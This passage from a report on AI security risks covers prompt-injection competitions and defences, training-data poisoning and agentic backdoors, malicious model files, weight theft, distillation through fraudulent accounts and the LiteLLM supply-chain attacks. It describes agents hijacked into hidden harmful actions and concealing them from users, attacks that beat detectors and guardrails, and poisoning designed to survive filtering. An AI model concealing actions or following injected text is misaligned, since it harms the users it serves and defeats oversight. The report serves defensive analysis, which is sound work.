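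Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later competition that dealt only with indirect injection. In it, 464 people attacked 13 models on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Each scenario had an ordinary task for the agent, a place where an attacker could plausibly insert text, and a harmful action that participants tried to make the agent take. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the action and concealed it in its final reply. Participants could see the agent's response and revise their text before submitting it for judgement.

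Gray Swan turns successful attacks from its competitions into a fixed test. Anthropic published results for 1,804 of these attacks, which were chosen because they worked on several models and cover 37 scenarios. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, for its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that OpenAI trained it through self-play.

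| Test | Attempts | Success rate | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition, 22 models | About 1.8 million | 27.1% indirect and 5.7% direct, per session | Yes, people could revise their attacks |
| Gray Swan competition, 13 models | 271,588 | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model | Yes, people saw each response |
| Fixed Gray Swan attacks, Claude Fable 5.1 | 7,124 runs | 0.1% at one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | No |
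| GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra, indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% | Automated attacker, trained in advance |

These rates are not directly comparable. Participants in the Gray Swan competition saw the conversation preceding their text and knew which tool call they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

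The fixed test has the opposite bias, because nobody adjusted the attacks to Claude Fable 5.1. The model's rate is also based on only five successful attacks. Anthropic's blocking classifiers diverted 23% of the runs to an older model, as they would for customers, but the older model resisted about equally well. Other developers' models did much worse on the same attacks. Attacks on the best of them succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and for most of the others the rate was between 24% and 53%.

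A model with a low attack success rate per attempt can still be vulnerable to many different attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, 0.5%, but participants succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against every model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. One attack template, with minor changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

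The competition gave little evidence that more capable models are safer. Across the 13 models, attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. How the developer had trained the model seemed to matter more than its capability.

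Such results go out of date quickly because both the models and the attacks change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the Gray Swan competition between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a newer contest against production agent harnesses, the finished software that surrounds a model when customers use it. The newer contest should reflect a deployer's real exposure better than a test of the model alone.

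### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, that chance is about 63%. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers it to about 10%, but making 1,000 attempts raises it back to about 63%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so the claims agent could easily receive that many.

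Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, a single attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached 86% by the tenth. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

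The calculation can also err in the other direction, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. An attacker who sees a refusal can change the wording, and an attack that succeeds against one target may work on others. Defenders should notice a hundred strange invoices from one address, but only if they monitor what the agent receives, and they also need to be able to block the sender.

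### Defences inside and beside the model

The easiest defence is to mark which text is trusted and tell the model how to treat the rest. After EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral recommended labelling outside content and telling the model never to act on commands inside it. A month later, Nasr and colleagues published tests of 12 defences, including a well-known marking method, Spotlighting, and another that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks, but exceeded 95% for both methods when the attacker could adapt to the defence.

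Training changes how strongly the model favours one source of instructions over another. Developers show the model examples of attacks and reward it for continuing with the legitimate task. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the standard AgentDojo benchmark. Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. More examples don't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may mostly contain variations on one attack.

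A separate classifier can check the model's inputs or outputs. It doesn't require retraining the main model, and it can block careless or widely copied attacks. But the classifier is also a learned model, and it fails to detect some attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages. For the insurer, this would delay honest customers' claims.

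Anthropic uses probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and in its coding product a classifier can also block dangerous tool calls. An attack would have to get past both checks, which helps most if they fail for different reasons. Nasr and colleagues still got past several guardrails used together. According to VentureBeat, safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which still offers little protection against a patient attacker.

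Nasr and colleagues deliberately made their tests harsh, giving the attacker large amounts of computing power and, for the detectors, feedback on how suspicious each text looked. Two of the 12 defences mainly addressed jailbreaking. Still, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, whereas the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in an online contest collectively succeeded in every scenario. A vendor's claim to block nearly all injections therefore means little unless someone has tried hard to defeat that particular product.

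### Better models or containment

The case for solving the problem in the model rests on how quickly attack success rates have fallen. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. Direct attacks now fail 99.99% of the time. On the fixed Gray Swan test, the rate at which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 to 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

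Training could still work despite the defeats of 2025. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when developers generated fresh attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI's training with an automated attacker is closer to that approach than the defences Nasr and colleagues broke, most of which relied on fixed collections of examples. However, the protection in image recognition extended only to the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach both to train Astra and to test it, so attackers who try other methods may well succeed more than 0.21% of the time.

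David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix like the one for database injection, and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar view from their data. Attacks that broke the most resistant model worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, which suggests a common weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions. The researchers call for designs that limit what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from determining its actions.

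Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "solved". A spam filter can miss one message in 500 and still be good, because each miss does little harm, but a payment agent that follows one malicious instruction in 500 could lose a lot of money to a persistent attacker. The next attack also may not resemble earlier ones. On present evidence, containment is the stronger approach wherever a single successful attack would be expensive, because a limit in the payment software still holds after the model fails.

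However, containment doesn't stop harmful actions that an agent's permissions allow. The harmful actions in the Gray Swan competition were close to the agents' normal work. In one scenario, attackers tried to make an email-sorting agent mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, which it could do with the permissions its job required. Likewise, a claims agent with authority to pay up to £2,000 can still pay a fraudulent claim for £1,900. The insurer can limit that loss in software, but preventing it depends on the model ignoring the fraudster's instructions or a person checking the claim.

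## Poisoned training data, tampered models and stolen models

A flaw in a model's weights is harder to remove than a malicious invoice because it affects everyone who uses the model and may stay hidden for months. An attacker can cause such a flaw by planting text in the training data or altering the model before it reaches the user. Other attackers do damage by copying the model without changing it.

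### Getting text into the training data

Language models get most of their early training data from the open web, so an attacker can poison it by publishing text that the developer will later collect, without access to the developer's systems. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways to do this in 2023. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new text there. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, and Carlini's group estimated that up to 6.5% of its text could be manipulated.

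Comment sections offer a wider target. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on live sites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with their own text, then put the pages through the cleaning steps used for a large open dataset. The software that extracts readable text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages with surviving comments, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality.

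Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%, which is small but about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same dataset (0.067%). To get 250 poisoned pages into the final data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could manage.

The estimate assumes an attacker can post on every page with a comment section, although moderators and login requirements would block many posts. But it also counts attempts on pages without a comment section, which an attacker could skip. Without those attempts, the same calculation gives about 6,300 pages. Advertisements don't work for this purpose because the crawler doesn't save their text.

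### What a trigger does

Some poisoned text repeats a claim, such as that one carmaker is more reliable than another, in the hope that the model will repeat it too. To create a backdoor, an attacker instead writes documents that pair a trigger, usually a string of characters that hardly ever occurs elsewhere, with the behaviour the attacker wants. Because the model learns to predict what comes next, it learns to produce that behaviour after the trigger. Clean documents don't contain the string, so they don't contradict the pairing. The model behaves normally until somebody enters the trigger, and ordinary tests are very unlikely to include it.

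### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and two universities published evidence against researchers' general assumption that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data. If that assumption were true, large models would be safer, because even a tiny percentage of their data is an enormous amount of text.

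Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

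Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of randomly chosen tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how hard each token is to predict from those before it, and an increase of more than 50 indicated noticeably degraded text.

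The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not visibly protect it.

In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. The same was true when the team poisoned the fine-tuning data of a finished model.

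### A fixed count against a fixed percentage

The researchers counted an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, so 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with an attack that needs 0.1% of the training data, the share used in an earlier study. The last row shows a hypothetical model far larger than any in the experiment.

| Training data | Documents needed at 0.1% of tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents |
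|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | About 6 million | 0.000004% |

An attacker has to write about 22 times as much for the 13-billion-parameter model as for the smallest one if success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, the attacker writes the same amount for either model, and a larger crawl offers more places to plant them. One possible reason the number stays fixed is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

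The figure of 250 may not apply to every attack or model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The experiment also does not show that the pattern holds for the largest commercial models.

Souly and colleagues also put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves. Graf and colleagues found that when a developer uses a model to rewrite its training data, a practice that is now common, the rewriting removes gibberish attacks but preserves about two-thirds of planted false claims. Their planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poison than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The two studies therefore don't support the combined claim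 that an attacker needs 190,000 comments to plant a backdoor.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the whole route from poisoned web text to a working agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model on example answers and human preferences, and to let it practise command-line tasks with checkable results. The planted behaviour was a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over the victim's machine.

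One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths can occur naturally on a company's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after the model is in use. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once. It succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the largest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 13.1% with the smallest. A rare string hidden in material that the agent had to read worked much less often, on 10.5% of requests with the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on general tests stayed within a point of those of unpoisoned models.

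The attack's success depended heavily on the style of the poisoned documents. Some imitated an agent's conversation, with the trigger in the request and the command in the reply. Others stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for instance in a note about a software change. After all the clean training, the factual documents gave the 92.7% success rate and the imitation conversations only 3.2%. The more effective documents are also harder for developers to filter out, because a filter can detect stray conversation transcripts much more easily than a false sentence in a plausible technical note.

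These results show that clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor. They are weaker evidence about the fixed count. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, and all three models trained on the same amount of text. At the lowest rate, 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of requests, but in a single training run. In a run with 20 times as much poison, it worked on only 0.8%, so chance probably played a large part.

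Other evidence on persistence is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for some companies over others, without a trigger, and found that later training removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the attack was stronger in larger models. The trigger may explain the difference, because clean conversations can correct a general preference but seldom contain the exact circumstance that sets off a backdoor.

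The losses from a poisoned model fall mainly on deployers and their customers, who had no say in which web pages the developer collected. The developer could have chosen its sources more carefully and filtered them, although a filter would have to catch nearly everything. Website owners could moderate the comments on their sites, but they lose little if a model trained on them goes wrong. The deployer can still restrict the commands its agent may run. This works whatever the trigger is, because the harmful command must eventually reach the deployer's software.

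### Model files that run code

A downloaded model can harm its user much more directly. Software saves a model by serialising it, which means turning it into a file that another program can load. Many Python programs use a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects as well as the data. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Loading a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's code with the user's permissions, before the user has run the model.

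Attackers have used this method on public repositories. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes model files on Hugging Face that ran system commands as soon as they were loaded, to download another file. The security company ReversingLabs found two models containing malicious code that Hugging Face's checks had not marked as unsafe. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, the models linked to web shells, programs that let an attacker send commands to a computer remotely. *Models Are Codes* (2024) lists other routes, including taking over a legitimate developer's account and exploiting flaws in a repository's upload process.

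A repository's popularity is a poor sign of its safety. Hive Security, a security blog, describes a fake OpenAI repository that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and recorded 244,000 downloads in 18 hours before its removal. The blog gives no number of infected computers, and a download doesn't prove that anyone ran the code. Still, the case suggests that a malicious upload can spread widely before anyone removes it.

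Safer formats solve this particular problem. Hugging Face developed one called safetensors with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Stability AI. According to the security company Checkmarx, it avoids the code execution that pickle allows. A safetensors file holds the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading it involves only reading data. ReversingLabs says that people still use pickle because it is convenient, and that banning it would conflict with the openness of a platform where people share many kinds of project.

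The protection covers only the weights file. A repository may also contain scripts that the model needs, and some loading software has a setting that runs them. If the insurer switched that setting on, the safe format would not protect it from malicious code in those scripts. The insurer could refuse models that need outside code, or load them on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer files.

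Here the first victim is whoever loads the file. The publisher could have prevented the damage by using a safer format, the repository by scanning the upload better, and the user by declining to run the file. None of these measures would catch the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted, because those consist of ordinary weights, which contain no code for a scanner to find. A valid signature or fingerprint would not reveal them either.

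### Fine-tuning a model from another company

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning changes the same weights that store this behaviour. A deployer that retrains a model on its own material may therefore unintentionally remove some of the refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this problem in a 2023 paper, "Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" The developer's safety tests apply to the model as sold, so an insurer that trains it on old claims would need to repeat them afterwards.

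Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service without access to the weights.

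Contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and an attacker could infiltrate one. A less obvious risk is that the insurer's old claims files are full of emails and invoices from strangers, some of whom may be fraudsters, and a model trained on those files learns from what they wrote. Adding more honest claims might not dilute the effect of a few hundred dishonest ones. The insurer would bear most of the loss, but in this case it would also have been in the best position to prevent it, by checking the files and testing the trained model.

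### Theft of the weights

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards through fine-tuning. The developer can neither monitor them nor take the copy back. A thief might obtain the weights by breaking into the developer's systems, bribing an employee or attacking a company that hosts the model.

Model weights can leak from anyone who holds a copy, so each additional recipient adds risk. Two well-known leaks happened without any reported break-in at the developer. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In early 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

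When a model is stolen, the developer loses the commercial value of its work, and the thief may use the unrestricted model in ways that harm other people. Only the developer and those it trusts with copies can prevent the theft, by limiting who can reach the weights and watching for large transfers out of their systems. This includes a deployer that fine-tunes a model. If the insurer trained a model on claims files, a stolen copy might also reveal customers' information that the model had memorised.

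### Extraction through ordinary queries

An attacker may be able to learn something about the weights just by using the model's API. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered part of the weights of commercial models in this way. Their method depends on the model's final step, in which it turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

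scores = **W** × internal list

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the model's internal width, *h*, is usually only a few thousand. No matter how many prompts the attacker sends, at most *h* of the resulting lists of scores are linearly independent, and every other list is a weighted sum of those. The attacker can therefore find *h* by counting the independent lists, and can use the same data to recover the matrix **W**, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

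Commercial APIs typically returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By raising the scores of different tokens in turn, the researchers could make each one appear in the results and calculate its original score.

Researchers extracted the complete final weight matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They also found the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its whole final matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. The attack is now mainly of historical interest, and it never produced a usable copy of a model, because nearly all of the weights lie in earlier layers. It mattered because it showed that an API feature that seemed harmless could expose weights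 a company believed were secret. The developers bore the small loss, and only they could fix the cause.

Copying what a model does can be easier than recovering its weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), a study of the models that turn text into numbers for document search, puts the cost of training a substitute for a commercial model from OpenAI or Cohere at under $300. For the OpenAI model, the cost was about $88 for the model's outputs and up to $198 for computing time.

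### Copying behaviour on a large scale

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In the disputed cases, a company distills a competitor's model without permission, often through false accounts.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven companies and gave much larger figures.

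| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two companies obtained exchanges less directly. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect its users' exchanges with American models.

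Much of the copying targeted Claude's reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. A student model learns more from a strong model's reasoning than from its answers alone, so developers often hide or summarise the reasoning. Alibaba told Claude to repeat its reasoning in the visible reply. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encoded reference that replaced the hidden reasoning, then got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

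The accused companies may also have harmed their own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. Some requests contained internal code and working passwords. Anthropic also says that Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude, including many that had arrived through model-routing services popular in the United States and Europe. A deployer that chooses a supplier by name therefore can't be sure that the supplier will process the data itself.

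These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute. The large numbers of exchanges also don't show how much they improved the other companies' models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a June article on the accusation against Alibaba, quoted Tian Feng, who called the claims an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. His point about distillation is fair, but it doesn't answer the allegations about false accounts and customers' data.

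The US government has supported the broad accusation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that named six developers, StepFun and five from Anthropic's list (not Xiaomi or SenseTime). The advisory's details need some care. For example, it says DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but these include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025.

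Preventing distillation is difficult because each request can look like ordinary paid use. Anthropic looks for linked accounts, blocks suspicious requests, summarises Claude's reasoning and sometimes asks customers to prove their identity. These measures can protect one model but leave another exposed. Zhipu reportedly gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) is pessimistic about stopping distillation altogether.

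The developer loses part of its lead, and the public may be exposed to a copied model that has the original's abilities without its safeguards. Honest deployers can also be harmed. Criminals get some of the access by using API keys stolen from legitimate customers, who could reduce that risk by guarding their keys and capping spending. The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. An insurer whose gateway mixes its requests with those of many other customers might wrongly come under suspicion and receive worse answers without being told.

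## Compromised software, gateways and tools around the model

A thief who copies a large model needs expensive hardware to run it, but a stolen API key works at once on someone else's account. Most of these keys sit in the software around the model. A gateway usually holds one for every model provider its owner uses. An agent platform, which is software for running and supervising agents, also holds the passwords and access tokens that let those agents read email, change code or move money. (An access token is a secret string that lets a program act for an account. It has nothing to do with the fragments of text that a model reads.)

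LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives access to more than 100 model APIs through a single format. Organisations that run it as a shared server store their provider keys in its database, so a break-in on that server exposes every model account it uses, as PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains. Criminals use such keys to run models at the owner's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking.

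Keys can also leak without an attacker. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy API keys in plain text into spending logs and monitoring records. In April it disclosed a database-injection flaw in the code that validates callers' keys. These are ordinary programming mistakes, but in a gateway they put many accounts at risk at once.

### The malicious releases of March 2026

Python programmers install most shared code from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository. Attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 there at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions stole credentials from the computers that installed them.

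The attack began with a different product, a security scanner called Trivy. A group known as TeamPCP tampered with it on 19 March, using an access token stolen three weeks earlier, according to Akamai (2026). LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions, ran the tampered Trivy because it was not set to fetch a specific version. The scanner shared an environment with every other step of the pipeline (Dholakia and Jaff, *Security Townhall Updates*, 2026), and the attackers took long-lived credentials for publishing releases from that environment.

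Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible. All versions of LiteLLM together are normally downloaded about 1,700 times a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute. Over 152 minutes, they come to about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate.

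PyPI inferred from the same numbers that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned, meaning they took the newest version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway with its components, were not affected because the company had pinned those components to specific versions.

The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's caveat that these figures are a reconstruction of exposure and need independent verification. They are better read as an estimate of how many could have lost credentials than as a count of confirmed losses. Australian police have since charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP.

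### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM replaced the stolen credentials and paused its releases. On 30 March it announced a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security checks, so that a tampered scanner could no longer reach the publishing credentials. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces a permanent publishing token with one that expires quickly. An outside firm audited the gateway, and the company began paying people who reported flaws.

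These measures closed the route that the attackers had used, but the next attacker got in through a platform for running agents, one of the new products LiteLLM was building. The company used the platform itself and opened it to public preview on 8 May.

### From an exposed key to a malicious release

The company published its own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), two days after the October attack. On 27 May, someone added a configuration file to one of LiteLLM's public code repositories on GitHub. The file contained the master key to the company's agent platform. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the change and recognised that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting a public file doesn't remove copies that other people have already made, and the key still worked 136 days later.

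On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform. LiteLLM had built the platform as an experiment in which agents wrote code and submitted it to GitHub as pull requests, which are proposed changes for someone to review. The agents did this with an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The token could rewrite any repository and remove any rule, although the agents only needed to propose changes. GitHub grants this kind of token after the user has passed two-factor authentication and doesn't ask for the second factor again, even for sensitive actions.

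The attacker took the token and used it to collect more. They added code to internal repositories that exposed any secrets the build system could access, and obtained the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. They also got into several other internal systems, where they looked mainly for keys to model providers.

The attacker had several identities and could propose a change from one account and approve it from another, which would look like normal work. They tried to make the repository that publishes LiteLLM fetch its code from a malicious source. Strict approval rules blocked the attempt, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable the rules and push the change.

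Normally, an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account that works only from a physical device in the company's office approves it. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to publish bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, which were enough to meet the relaxed rule. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway, and thinks the attacker avoided doing so to keep conspicuous entries out of the audit logs. The stricter rule might therefore have led to earlier detection, but it would not have stopped a determined attacker.

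On 21 October, LiteLLM's official pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 with the malware inside, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. In its first report, the company wrote that the attacker had overcome "multiple independent security controls", but the controls were not fully independent, because a single token could switch off several of them.

The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that it collected cloud credentials, browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database, among other things. Installing a clean version on top did not solve the problem, so PyTorchKR advised users to delete the malicious files first, then reinstall and replace every secret the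 computer could access.

### What 49,000 downloads mean

According to Wang, the malicious version of LiteLLM was published on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC and removed at 13:23, about 103 minutes later. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads.

49,000 ÷ 103 ≈ 475 downloads a minute

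LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00. If downloads came at a steady rate, there had been almost 38,000 by then. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, nearly an hour longer than the PyPI release, because it was early morning in California and the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but download counts are an unreliable measure of the number of victims. Build servers often reinstall their components for each test, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads in an afternoon. Security firms and mirror sites download new packages automatically, and some copies end up on machines that hold no useful secrets. The count can also be too low, because a company might download the package once and copy it to a hundred servers, and PyPI's figures exclude the Docker images.

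There is better evidence that at least some customers lost credentials. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the accounts could use. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

### Where the chain could have broken

| Step | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
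| Someone publishes the master key | A scanner that rejects any file containing a key |
| The key keeps working for 136 days | Revocation, followed by a test that the old key fails |
| An outsider opens the agent platform | Access only from the company's own network or devices |
| The platform yields an owner's token | A separate account that can open pull requests and do nothing else |
| Internal workflows give up more tokens | Secrets available only to code that a second person has reviewed |
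| The owner's token disables the approval rules | Rules that no single account can lift |
| Two stolen tokens publish a release | Approval from a physical device, enforced outside GitHub |
| Customers install the new version | Pinned versions, or a waiting period before installing |

Revoking the key would have been the easiest of these measures. Restricting the account would have been the most robust, because it would have limited the damage from any break-in at the agent platform, including one nobody had foreseen. With a restricted account, the attacker could have used the stolen token to propose bad code, but not to approve or publish it.

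Customers controlled only the item in the last row. After the March attack, PyPI recommended a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. Since PyPI had removed both sets of malicious releases within three hours, a three-day cooldown would have kept out all of them. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a scanner that lets those through. It still depends on somebody else finding the malware in time, and would not help against code that did nothing for its first week.

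Using fewer software components also reduces the risk of compromise. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript and two Python packages, including the official library of the model developer Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's API directly and does not install the library.

The insurer rents its gateway from an outside company, so it could not have applied a cooldown to the gateway and might not have known which version was running. It would still have had to replace any keys it had given that company, and would have depended on the company to tell it that they needed replacing.

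### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

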